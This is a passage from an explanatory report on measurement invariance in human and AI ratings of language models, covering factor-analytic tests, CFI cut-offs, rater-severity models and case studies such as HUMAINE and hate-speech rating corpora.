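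Results from another reweighting method are more favourable to balance. *Graph-Preference Learning* addresses the problem that people who give feedback are often connected to each other, so well-connected groups can dominate the data. It adjusts each person's weight to match a chosen population. In tests on simulated networks and on preference data for language models, this recovered the population's preferences more accurately and reduced differences in performance between language groups. The method corrected a known imbalance, but this doesn't establish how much imbalance ordinary rater pools have.

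*Population Fidelity* (2026) examined how well models reproduce the survey answers of real populations before and after fine-tuning for a particular culture. Across 1,440 comparisons within demographic subgroups, German fine-tuning improved the match in 42.5% and worsened it in 49.7%. Mexican fine-tuning improved it in 40.8% and worsened it in 48.5%. Even within the target country, each kind of fine-tuning improved only 18 of 48 comparisons. The study did not attempt to replicate the lottery experiment, since it did not train on balanced preference ratings, but it shows that training a model for a population can leave it no closer to that population's answers.

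## What measurement invariance is and how it is tested

Black participants in the study by Ali and colleagues rated chatbot answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, but they may have had the same impression and given it a higher score. Psychologists faced this problem with ability tests and attitude surveys long before chatbots existed, and they developed ways to test whether a set of questions works the same way in different groups.

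### The definition

A questionnaire measures something that nobody can observe directly, such as how trustworthy a rater finds a response. Psychologists call this the construct. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, used a definition from earlier work by Mellenbergh:

F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* is a person's answers, *w* is the person's level on the construct, *v* is the person's group, and F is the distribution of the answers given the variables after the bar. Measurement invariance holds if the distribution of *x* does not depend on *v* once *w* is known. Older and younger raters who find a response equally trustworthy would then choose each option equally often.

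Groups can have different average scores on an invariant questionnaire. Older people may really trust a model more, for example, and their scores would show it. A questionnaire that is invariant for one demographic trait may not be invariant for combinations of traits. Meredith points out that questions that work the same way for men and women may stop doing so when researchers divide each sex by age.

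### The factor model and four levels of invariance

Because nobody can observe *w*, researchers need a model that connects it to the answers. The usual one is the factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the average answer people give when the construct is at zero. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the construct, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer, including carelessness. Each question has its own intercept and loading, and invariance requires that a question's intercept and loading be the same in every group.

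*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, distinguishes four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one above it in the table.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the construct goes with other variables |
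| Scalar | Intercepts | Group averages as well |
| Strict | Variance of the errors | The same as scalar |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, younger raters treat honesty and politeness as parts of one quality while older raters treat them as two. Metric invariance lets researchers compare between groups how strongly trust rises with a feature such as answer length. They can also compare the size of the gap between two models, because the intercept drops out when they subtract one model's average from the other's. Only scalar invariance supports a claim such as "older people trust this model more".

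Psychologists disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test it, because unequal errors don't directly affect comparisons of averages on the construct. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary. Meredith was concerned about fairness in selecting employees or students. If a test is noisier for one group, two equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of passing.

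Unequal errors matter more when a question has only two options, as many safety labels do. Suppose two groups see a conversation as equally harmful, one unit below the level at which they would call it unsafe. If their errors have a standard deviation of 1, they call it unsafe 16% of the time. If one group's errors instead have a standard deviation of 2, that group calls it unsafe 31% of the time and appears much stricter. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) find in *Does strict invariance matter?* that scalar invariance is enough to compare groups' averages on the construct when questions have several ordered options, but not when they have two.

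Comparing individuals is harder still. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that even when scalar invariance holds, people from different groups with the same total score may have different expected levels of the construct. This matters when comparing individual raters, but studies of AI models usually compare averages.

### Same view, different scores

Suppose younger and older raters score two models for trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Both groups hold the same view of the models, with model A at 0.8 on the construct and model B at 0.3. Younger raters have an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 1.0. The table shows the average scores if older raters use the scale differently.

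| Raters | Intercept | Loading | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.80 | 3.30 | 0.50 |
| Older, more generous | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.20 | 3.70 | 0.50 |
| Older, less responsive | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.56 | 3.21 | 0.35 |
| Older, both | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 |

If older raters are more generous, an analyst would wrongly conclude that they trust both models more, but the gap between the models is still correct, so the ranking within each group is unaffected. The lower loading shrinks the gap in older raters' scores to 0.35, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that older people see less difference between the models, although Model A still comes first in both groups.

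The higher intercept can distort a combined ranking if the models have different mixes of raters. Suppose 80% of model A's raters are younger and 80% of model B's are older. A then averages 3.88 and B averages 3.62, which cuts A's true lead of 0.5 roughly in half. If the true lead were 0.2, B would come out ahead. Giving each model the same mix of raters, as random assignment does, prevents this even if the mix doesn't match the population.

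Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of unequal loadings. Suppose the groups now disagree: younger people place A 0.5 above B, and older people place B 0.6 above A. With equal numbers from each group, B should win by 0.05. If older people's loading is 0.7, their preference for B shows up as 0.42, and A wins by 0.04. The group with the higher loading has more influence on the result even though the sample is balanced.

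### Testing with multigroup factor analysis

Researchers cannot test measurement invariance with a single question. If older people score a model 0.4 higher on one question, they could have a higher intercept or a more favourable view of the model, and the data would be the same in either case. Researchers therefore ask several questions about the same construct and check whether the answers relate to that construct in the same way in each group. The standard method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis.

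In each group, the factor model predicts that the average answer to a question equals its intercept plus its loading times the group's average on the construct. It also predicts that the covariance of two questions, which measures how much their answers rise and fall together, equals the product of their loadings times the variance of the construct. Software searches for the values that bring these predictions closest to the data.

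The researcher then fits a series of stricter models:

1. Fit the same factor model in all groups, with separate loadings and intercepts for each. If it fits well, configural invariance holds.
2. Require each question to have the same loading in all groups and fit the model again. If the fit is hardly worse, metric invariance holds.
3. Require equal intercepts too. If the fit is again hardly worse, scalar invariance holds, and the researcher can compare the groups' averages on the construct.
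4. Require equal error variances, if the purpose calls for strict invariance.

Suppose four questions about trust all have a loading of 1 in both groups. Older raters score a model higher than younger raters by 0.2 points on three of the questions and by 0.6 on the fourth. The third step requires equal intercepts, so a single difference in trust has to account for all four gaps. The best-fitting difference is about 0.3, which is too large for three questions and much too small for the fourth. With enough raters, the fit is clearly worse than at the second step.

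If older raters were simply more generous and scored the model 0.4 higher on every question, the test would not detect it, because a real difference in trust of 0.4 would produce the same pattern of scores. The test can only detect bias that affects some questions more than others. Passing a scalar test is therefore weaker evidence of comparable scores than it sounds.

### How much worse a fit may get

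Researchers once judged each step with a chi-square test of whether the fit had worsened significantly. Chi-square grows with the sample, so a large study rejects invariance over trivial differences. Most now look at the comparative fit index, or CFI:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The numerator is the factor model's misfit, and df (degrees of freedom) is the misfit expected by chance. The denominator is the misfit of a baseline model in which the questions are unrelated. Both grow with sample size, so their ratio stays fairly stable. By the usual rule, invariance holds if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 at each step.

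The rule goes back to a 2002 paper in which Cheung and Rensvold simulated two groups and examined 20 measures of fit. They recommended the change in CFI and two similar measures because these did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that were not invariant and found that a cut-off of 0.002 worked well (*Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*).

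The result can depend on which of the two cut-offs is used. If the baseline misfit is 2,000 and the factor model's misfit rises from 20 to 34, the CFI falls by 0.007, from 0.990 to 0.983. This drop passes the usual rule but fails the stricter one. If the questions were less closely related and the baseline misfit were only 1,000, the same rise in misfit would lower the CFI by 0.014, which fails both rules.

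No single cut-off is likely to suit every questionnaire. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* proposes deriving a cut-off for each study from a simulation based on the researcher's own model and data. Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, notes that the usual criteria rest on a few simulations with two groups, and tests them with 10 to 50 groups and categorical answers. A survey of chatbot users in many countries, with four or five answer options per question, is more like Sokolov's simulations than the two-group simulations. A report that a questionnaire "passed" at 0.01 is therefore only weak reassurance unless it also gives the size of the remaining differences.

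### When some questions fail

Full invariance is uncommon. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports 174 new tests on published psychological studies. Of these tests, 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely.

A common remedy is partial invariance. The researcher finds the questions responsible for the poor fit, lets their loadings or intercepts differ between groups, and keeps the rest equal. In the four-question example, letting the fourth question's intercept differ reduces the estimated difference in trust from 0.3 to 0.2, and the other 0.4 points of the gap on that question are attributed to the question itself. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, two questions with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare averages. Earlier studies disagreed about this, but a detailed simulation found that partial invariance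 works under various conditions.

Searching for the faulty questions one by one is slow and partly subjective, especially with many groups. The alignment method finds them in one step. It starts from the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then chooses each group's average and spread on the construct so that as many questions as possible have similar loadings and intercepts across groups and the differences are concentrated in a few. As a rule of thumb, the method works when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, although it has also done well in simulations where half of them differed.

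Both methods assume that most questions work properly. In the example, they would give a difference of 0.2, since only one question departs from that figure. But the true difference could be 0.6, with older raters answering the first three questions 0.4 points too low. The data would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require outside evidence, such as interviews in which raters explain how they understood each question.

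### Differential item functioning

Researchers who develop tests often study one question at a time. They speak of differential item functioning when people from two groups answer a question differently although they stand at the same level on the construct. One way to test for it is to add a group term to the factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + β × group + error

If *group* is 1 for older raters and 0 for younger ones, β is how much higher older raters score a question than younger raters with the same level of trust. It is 0.4 for the fourth question in the example. This is called uniform differential item functioning because the difference is the same at every level of trust. If the loadings differ, the difference changes with the level of trust, and detecting this requires an added term for the interaction between group and trust. This approach needs fewer people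 than multigroup factor analysis.

Meredith argues that such bias probably arises when a question also measures other qualities by accident. Suppose a form includes the statement "I would act on this answer without checking it". Agreement depends on how trustworthy the answer seems and on how confident people are that they can check facts online. If older people are less confident, they may agree more often for a reason unrelated to the model.

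For answers in ordered categories, researchers often use item response theory, which models the probability of each answer option. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) used both methods to examine whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. In item response models, thresholds between the answer options replace the intercept used in factor analysis. Raters in a group with higher thresholds need to see a better response before they rate it "good" rather than "fair".

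### Separating the rater from the response

The models above compare groups. The many-facet Rasch model also gives each rater a severity of their own. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that a rater gives a response the score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the question, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is that rater's threshold for moving up to score *k*. Widely spaced thresholds indicate a rater who avoids the ends of the scale.

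If θ is 1.0, δ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3, an average rater's log odds of "good" over "fair" are 0.5. A lenient rater with ρ = −0.5 has log odds of 1.0 and chooses "good" 2.7 times as often as "fair". A severe rater with ρ = 0.5 chooses the two equally often. The response is the same in both cases, so under the model the difference comes from the raters.

The model can separate a rater's harshness from the quality of the responses only if raters overlap. When several people rate the same responses, a harsh rater stands out. If French raters score only French answers and German raters score only German ones, a researcher can't tell from the ratings whether the French answers are worse or the French raters are harsher. To study groups, a researcher can split ρ into a group average and each person's deviation from it, as in the multilevel model for safety labels.

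Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's early work on summarization, in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 19 sources on four qualities. On raw scores, T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

This shows that rater severity could change a ranking, but the new ranking is uncertain. The researchers could not estimate a single model covering all the sources, so they fitted one for each source. The adjusted scores are therefore comparable only if raters were, on average, equally strict towards every source. Many summaries also had only one rater.

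### What cancels in a pairwise comparison

A rater who compares two responses side by side applies the same standards to both. Suppose that the rater privately scores each response by the factor model and picks the one with the higher score. The difference between the two scores is:

loading × (view of A − view of B) + difference between the errors

General severity or generosity cannot bias a pairwise leaderboard, even if each model has a different mix of raters, because the intercept drops out when two models are compared.

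The loading remains, and its effect depends on why it is low. If the gap between the models is 0.5 and the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 1, younger raters choose A 69% of the time. If older raters are less sensitive to trustworthiness, their loading of 0.7 lowers this to 64%. But if they see the difference just as clearly and only give scores that are closer together, their errors shrink in proportion and they also choose A 69% of the time. Doubling the errors would lower A's share from 69% to 60%, although noisier judgement doesn't shift average scores.

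Allowing ties brings back a difference in how people use the form. Suppose raters name a winner only if one private score exceeds the other by a minimum amount, 0.2 for younger people and 0.6 for older people. If both groups see the same gap of 0.5 and are equally consistent, the older group will still report more ties.

| Result | Younger raters | Older raters |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 62% | 46% |
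| Tie | 14% | 40% |
| B wins | 24% | 14% |
| A's share, counting a tie as half a win | 69% | 66% |
| A's share, leaving ties out | 72% | 77% |

Older raters appear to like A less than younger raters do if the analyst counts ties as half a win, but more if the analyst drops ties. Dropping ties also unbalances the sample. Each group made 1,000 comparisons, but only 596 of the older raters' votes remain, compared with 860 of the younger raters', so older raters supply 41% of the remaining votes.

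By the same calculation, the difference in overall tie rates between HUMAINE's youngest and oldest groups would change A's share by only about half a percentage point. A group's tendency to choose ties could matter more for questions with many ties, such as HUMAINE's question on trust, ethics and safety.

Pairwise comparison also doesn't prevent bias towards one type of model. Suppose people are asked which answer is more accurate, and one group adds 0.4 to its private score for any long answer. If model B is more accurate by 0.2 but model A writes longer answers, that group sees A as ahead by 0.2 and chooses it 58% of the time instead of 42%. The votes alone aren't enough to tell whether the group's members misjudge accuracy or really find A's answers more accurate. If they had been asked which answer they preferred, a liking for long answers would be a legitimate part of their preference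 rather than a bias.

### Whether invariance is required

Psychologists disagree about what should follow when data fail an invariance test. Leitgöb and colleagues consider invariance necessary for valid comparison. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, reject this requirement for international surveys of values. Two of them, Welzel and Inglehart, developed the value scales in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

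Welzel and colleagues argue that many failures of invariance come from the arithmetic of scales with a fixed top and bottom, rather than from groups understanding the questions differently. For example, if half of one group says yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the covariance of the answers can be as high as 0.25. If 95% of another group says yes to each, the covariance cannot exceed 0.0475. The questions will seem less closely connected in the second group, and their loadings will look lower, even if everyone understands them in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also report that such failures make no difference to how a scale relates to other variables.

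In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) raise three objections to Welzel and colleagues' argument. First, factor models for ordered categories already allow for answers that cluster at the end of a scale. Second, checking a scale against other variables assumes that the scores are comparable, which is the point in dispute. Third, Welzel and colleagues treat values as something researchers compose from the answers, like an index of social status built from income and schooling, without giving enough theoretical reason for doing so. The parts of such an index need not correlate in the same way in every group, whereas answers caused by an underlying value should. Welzel and colleagues reply to these and other critics in *Against the Mainstream*, where they offer a mathematical proof that failures of invariance are an artefact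 of differing group averages on closed scales.

The arithmetic is a concern for ratings of AI models because raters often give high scores. In the summarization data, most raters rarely used the lower end of the seven-point scale. A failed test on such ratings is weak evidence that groups understand a question differently, unless the researchers used a model for ordered categories. But even if the groups understand the question the same way, their scores may not be comparable. If one group gives most answers the highest score, it has little room to rate one model above another, and the gap between the models will look too small in its ratings.

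Other critics argue that invariance isn't necessary even in principle. An average over several questions is well defined whether or not the groups differ in the same way on each, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. In the four-question example, older raters do score the model 0.3 points higher on the questionnaire as a whole. Reporting 0.2 means discounting the fourth question, which may be an important part of trust. With more than two groups, partial invariance can also mean comparing different pairs of groups on different questions. On this view, researchers should drop a question only for a substantive reason, such as a bad translation, and never because a statistical test flagged it.

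This is a persuasive argument against discarding questions automatically, but it changes the claim that the data support. We can say that older raters gave higher scores on this form without establishing invariance, but we need invariance to say that they trust the model more, because the difference in scores may come from how the form works for different age groups. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* accordingly treats invariance as a causal matter and a failure of invariance as informative about the construct itself.

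Whether invariance is needed also depends on how the ratings will be used. *The mismeasure of culture* traces the standards to concerns about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals and considers them rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. Ranking models on a leaderboard is also very different from testing individuals. When the same people rate every model, differences in how generously they rate cancel out, so a failed test of equal intercepts is no reason to distrust the ranking. The critics are right about such rankings, but Meuleman and colleagues are right about claims that one group finds models safer, more biased or more emotionally aware than another group does, since a difference in intercepts alone could produce the whole gap. A developer who pools scores from several groups to train a reward model also needs similar loadings, or the groups that spread their scores most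 widely will have the most influence.

Whether measurement invariance matters for a single vote on which model is better overall depends on what the vote is meant to establish. If a company wants the model that most people choose, the vote is itself the outcome, not a measure of a hidden construct. If the company then advertises the winner as the most trustworthy model, it assumes that voters were judging trustworthiness and that different groups meant the same thing by it.

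## Tests of whether rating instruments work alike across groups

Before asking whether different groups mean the same thing by "trustworthy", researchers need to know whether raters separate trust from everything else they like about a model. HUMAINE's developers examined this in a pilot, for which Petrova and colleagues recruited 514 people who matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person used a different AI model for each of six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or a trip to Europe. They answered 30 questions about their experience, covering qualities such as usefulness, tone, transparency and cultural awareness.

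Petrova and colleagues expected five underlying qualities: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. But when they fitted a factor model with these five, some of the estimated correlations between qualities exceeded 1, such as the 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning. No real correlation can exceed 1, and an estimate like this usually means that the model has two factors where people's answers support only one. The researchers therefore merged some of the qualities and settled on the four that HUMAINE now uses.

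Raters may not distinguish even four qualities. Answers within each quality were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely answers to a set of questions agree) between 0.89 and 0.97, but this doesn't show that the four qualities are distinct from each other. The eight questions on task performance and reasoning had an alpha of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.80 between questions, so raters may have been recording one general impression. The eight questions on trust, ethics and safety had a lower average correlation, about 0.61, and the researchers also found trust to be the more distinct quality.

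The pilot's 30 questions would have allowed a comparison of groups, but the paper reports none. The main study asked only one question about each quality, which is too few to test whether trust, for example, means the same thing to older and younger people.

### What HUMAINE's factor analysis can show

Prolific found in its June 2026 report that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five answers. If the questions contribute equally, each has a loading of about 0.81, the square root of 0.65. The loadings differed by less than 0.04 between the UK and the US, between people aged 18–34 and those aged 55 or over, and between ethnic groups. Prolific concludes that people in different groups "are not using the instrument differently".

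A difference of 0.04 is small. If the loading were 0.81 in one group and 0.77 in another, the factor would explain 66% of the variance in one group's answers and 59% in the other's. This is fairly good evidence that the five answers are related in similar ways in every group, as configural and metric invariance require. It isn't a formal test, because Prolific gives no fit indices. Prolific also doesn't report whether the loadings are standardised, meaning divided by each group's own spread of answers. If they are, a group whose answers were all less spread out could still have the same loadings as everyone else.

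The conclusion is also broader than the evidence. Groups use a form in the same way only if their thresholds match as well as their loadings. On HUMAINE's form, the threshold is how much better one model must seem before a rater names it the winner instead of calling a tie. Prolific reports no test of thresholds, but the earlier HUMAINE data give a reason to run one. Tie rates rose with age for task performance but not for communication style, whereas a general reluctance to name winners would have raised both rates. A formal test could show whether the task question works differently for older people.

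Prolific attributes the dominant factor to a halo effect, in which raters who prefer one model overall tend to favour it on every question. This effect makes it easier for a question to pass the comparison of loadings across groups. Suppose that general liking for a model accounts for 64% of the variance in answers to the trust question, and that the rest reflects accuracy for younger people and politeness for older people. The question then has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor in both age groups, so the comparison shows no difference even though the groups partly mean different things by trust. If people copied their overall preference into every answer, even a meaningless question would pass.

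In 17% of HUMAINE's votes, raters favoured the losing model on at least one quality. After these votes, they were slightly less keen to use the winner again, averaging 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when all the qualities, or all but one, agreed. The separate questions therefore carry some information of their own. To find out whether groups understand these questions alike, researchers would have to examine the 35% of the variance that the general factor doesn't explain.

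Prolific links the 65% with the 66% ceiling on predicting votes because, if a rating is mostly one judgement, a predictor can at best recover that judgement. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% accuracy while explaining none of the variance. If impressions are normally distributed and there are no ties, a predictor with perfect knowledge of a rater's general impression would correctly predict the answer to a question with a loading of 0.81 about 80% of the time. The 65% also depends on the choice of questions. Asking for the overall winner a second time in different words would raise it without making the winner easier to predict from the conversation.

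### A formal test on hate-speech ratings

Hate speech researchers have written longer questionnaires, which allow the formal tests. For *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) drew on 98 definitions of hate speech and interviews with seven researchers, and ten experts helped write the questions. They had 170 people judge one hateful and one neutral social media post on 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence". They dropped the statements that fitted poorly and kept 13, which measure five qualities, including violence and groundless accusation.

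Of the 170 raters, 143 were aged 18 to 33, so the older group had at most 27 people. The table shows how much the fit worsened each time the researchers required something more to be equal in the two age groups.

| Requirement added | Rise in chi-square | Rise expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 8.8 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Equal intercepts | 4.4 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Equal error variances | 44.0 | 13 | 0.00003 |

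The questionnaire passed the metric and scalar tests and failed only the strict one. Sang and Stanton conclude that the age groups "do not exhibit measurement invariance", and that older people express different beliefs about content that advocates violence or makes groundless accusations, but their results don't support this. Unequal error variances mean that one group's answers are more scattered around what the construct predicts, and a group can answer less consistently while holding the same beliefs on average. A difference in beliefs would appear in the groups' averages on the five qualities. Scalar invariance allowed the researchers to compare those averages, but they don't report doing so.

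The passed tests are also weak evidence. Even without equality constraints, the factor model must estimate 49 parameters for the older group from at most 27 people. On a single question, comparing 27 people with 143 would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. The choice of posts also weakens the evidence, because almost any critical statement will attract more agreement for a hateful post than for a neutral one. The statements will therefore seem closely related even if raters understand them differently.

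Even the failure of strict invariance is less clear than its p-value suggests, because the paper's BIC, a measure of fit that penalises complicated models, favours the version with equal error variances. If the difference in error variances is real, it matters most for the yes-or-no labels that many hate-speech datasets use.

Sang and Stanton also divided raters at the median on each of five personality traits. The strict test failed again. For one trait, conscientiousness, the high and low groups also differed in their intercepts on the violence questions (p = 0.047). If this difference is real, the two groups answer some of these questions differently even when they see a post as equally violent. But with five traits and several sets of questions to test, chance could easily produce a result this close to the cut-off. The paper's conclusion that age and personality substantially influence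 labelling goes well beyond its evidence.

### Ratings of comments about one's own group

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has far more data. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) gathered 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit for *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, and 11,143 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated them. For each comment they rated, workers answered ten questions on topics from disrespect and insults to dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

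Each worker judged 26 comments, including six from a small set that many others also judged. This overlap lets the many-facet Rasch model estimate each rater's severity. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for their estimates of individual raters, meaning that nearly all the variation in those estimates reflects real differences between people. They argue that raters therefore don't need to agree with each other, as long as each is consistent.

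Adjusting for a rater's general strictness is not enough if the rater is stricter about some targets than others. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested for this by fitting one model to 19,686 ratings of comments aimed at Black people and another to 7,333 ratings of comments aimed at white people. They then calculated the difference between the two strictness estimates for each of the 4,276 people who had rated both kinds.

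The typical Black rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For the typical white rater, the odds were 0.97 times as high. If both raters had a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer for a comment targeting white people, their chances for an equally hateful comment targeting Black people would be 59% for the Black rater and 49% for the white rater.

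Political views, religion, gender and sexual orientation also predicted this difference, while income and education did not. For example, liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people. These traits were only weakly correlated with being Black in the sample, so race is unlikely to explain why they predicted the difference.

A broader model covered eight racial groups. Raters in most of these groups were more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latino raters, although they supplied plenty of ratings. The smaller groups had too little data for firm conclusions.

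Individuals varied widely within each group, as in the reanalysis of DICES. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested raters one at a time, most showed no significant lean towards either Black or white targets, partly because each person judged only a few comments of each kind and the test could detect only strong leans. A developer therefore could not reliably use such a test to identify particular raters whose standards shift.

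The make-up of the rater pool would have a modest effect on a typical comment's ratings. If the whole lean comes from how people rate comments about Black people, increasing the share of Black raters from 10% to 50% would raise the chance of a more hateful answer from 50% to about 54%. Some comments divide raters more. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, Black raters found an abusive comment aimed at a Black woman more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, though the two groups agreed about how violent it was. The researchers chose this comment as an illustration, so its differences are probably larger than average.

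The example also suggests that some questions may work differently for different groups, which the main analysis did not test. Sachdeva and colleagues fitted separate models for Black and white targets but held the difficulty of the ten questions fixed, so they tested whether raters apply the same standard to different targets while assuming that the questions work alike. The model also cannot be used to determine whose standard is right. It estimates a comment's hatefulness from everyone's ratings, so a group counts as more sensitive only in comparison with the other raters. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore avoid the word "bias".

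Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, reanalysed 44,813 records from the corpus to see which wording goes with high hate-speech scores among white raters and among raters of colour. They found mostly the same pattern in both groups. Letting the pattern differ by race explained 1.9% of the variance that the shared pattern left unexplained, or about 0.7% of the total variance.

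This agrees with other evidence that group differences are small, but it may be weaker evidence than it looks. Kennedy and colleagues' method produces one hate-speech score per comment, adjusted for who rated it. If Ostrowicki and Plisiecki used that score, as their description suggests, everyone who rated a comment was assigned the same score for it. Any difference by race would then reflect which comments each group happened to receive.

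### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models to rate text, and the same methods can test whether an instrument built for people also works for models. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, answer the corpus's ten questions. The models ranked the comments by hatefulness much as people had, with a rank correlation of 0.92. On 70 comments with over 200 human ratings each, all nine models were more likely than the median person to judge a comment hateful.

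How much stricter the models were than people depended on the question. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" and comparatively unlikely to say that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do. A scalar test checks for this kind of difference. A developer who compared people and models only on the overall label would overestimate how strict the models are.

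The answer options also did not work as intended for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before, but the five options did not follow this order in the models' ratings. The genocide question had already failed with human raters, and the corpus's developers had merged its five options into two. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so agreement between raters is poor evidence that the options work as intended.

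Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected model, the reversal would lower a 50% chance of a more hateful answer to 35%. That shift is larger than the difference between typical Black and white raters' responses to comments about Black people. The other five models, which score higher on general capability, showed no significant effect.

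Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether the models' strictness depended on the target of a comment. Across nine models and 14 target groups, 82 of the 126 combinations differed significantly from what the human ratings predicted. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human ratings predicted, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. With nearly 6,000 comments, even small differences can be statistically significant. The baseline is the judgements of American Mechanical Turk workers, so the comparison can't show whether the models overrated hate in comments about Muslims or the workers underrated it.

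### Questionnaires about AI

Other researchers have tested questionnaires about people's attitudes to AI or their use of it. Their results show which group differences cause problems when the questions concern AI, although the questionnaires don't ask anyone to judge a particular answer.

Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, developed a 20-question scale and gave it to 382 undergraduates at one American university. The questions cover, for example, whether students check facts in AI-written text or accept it by default. Scalar invariance held between women and men, between students who were and weren't the first in their family to attend university, and between students in science and technology and those in other fields. The comparative fit index (CFI) fell by no more than 0.002 at any step, which meets even the stricter cut-off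 that Meade and colleagues proposed.

The model's fit was only borderline, with CFIs of about 0.90, even before the researchers constrained any parameters to be equal across groups. A small drop in CFI after adding those constraints shows that the model describes the groups about equally well, but not that it describes either of them very well. The students also had a lot in common, including their university and language.

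For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed a more diverse population of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The researchers tested a model with one factor, general support for military AI, and another with separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses.

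| Requirement added | Change in CFI, one factor | Change in CFI, two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Equal intercepts | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| Equal error variances | −0.025 | −0.018 |

Both versions passed the metric test. At the scalar step, the one-factor version failed and the two-factor version narrowly passed by the usual cut-off of 0.01. The two factors had a correlation of 0.96, so they describe nearly the same attitude. Because such similar versions gave opposite results, it seems reasonable to treat the countries' averages as roughly comparable at best. Jungherr and colleagues say much the same and mostly compare how attitudes are related within countries, for which metric invariance is enough.

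The average answers to two of the questions show why equal intercepts fit poorly. One is about analysing satellite images to find supply routes, and the other is about a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

| Country | Satellite images | Attacks without human intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 1.19 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 1.18 |
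| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 0.97 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 0.54 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 0.52 |

Germans approve of the satellite use slightly more than Italians do, but Italians approve of the autonomous attacks half a point more than Germans do. A difference in general support for military AI cannot alone explain both results. Both groups may have understood every question, with Germans objecting more strongly to machines that kill on their own. An average over all six questions would hide that objection.

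### Whether country is the usual breaking point

These results fit the idea that ratings are comparable within a country but not between countries. One good reason to expect this is that international surveys need translation. The military questionnaire was translated from German into English and then into the other languages, and a phrase such as "completely appropriate" may not be equally strong in all of them. HUMAINE's similar loadings in the UK and the US are only weak evidence against this idea, because participants in both countries could read the same English questions.

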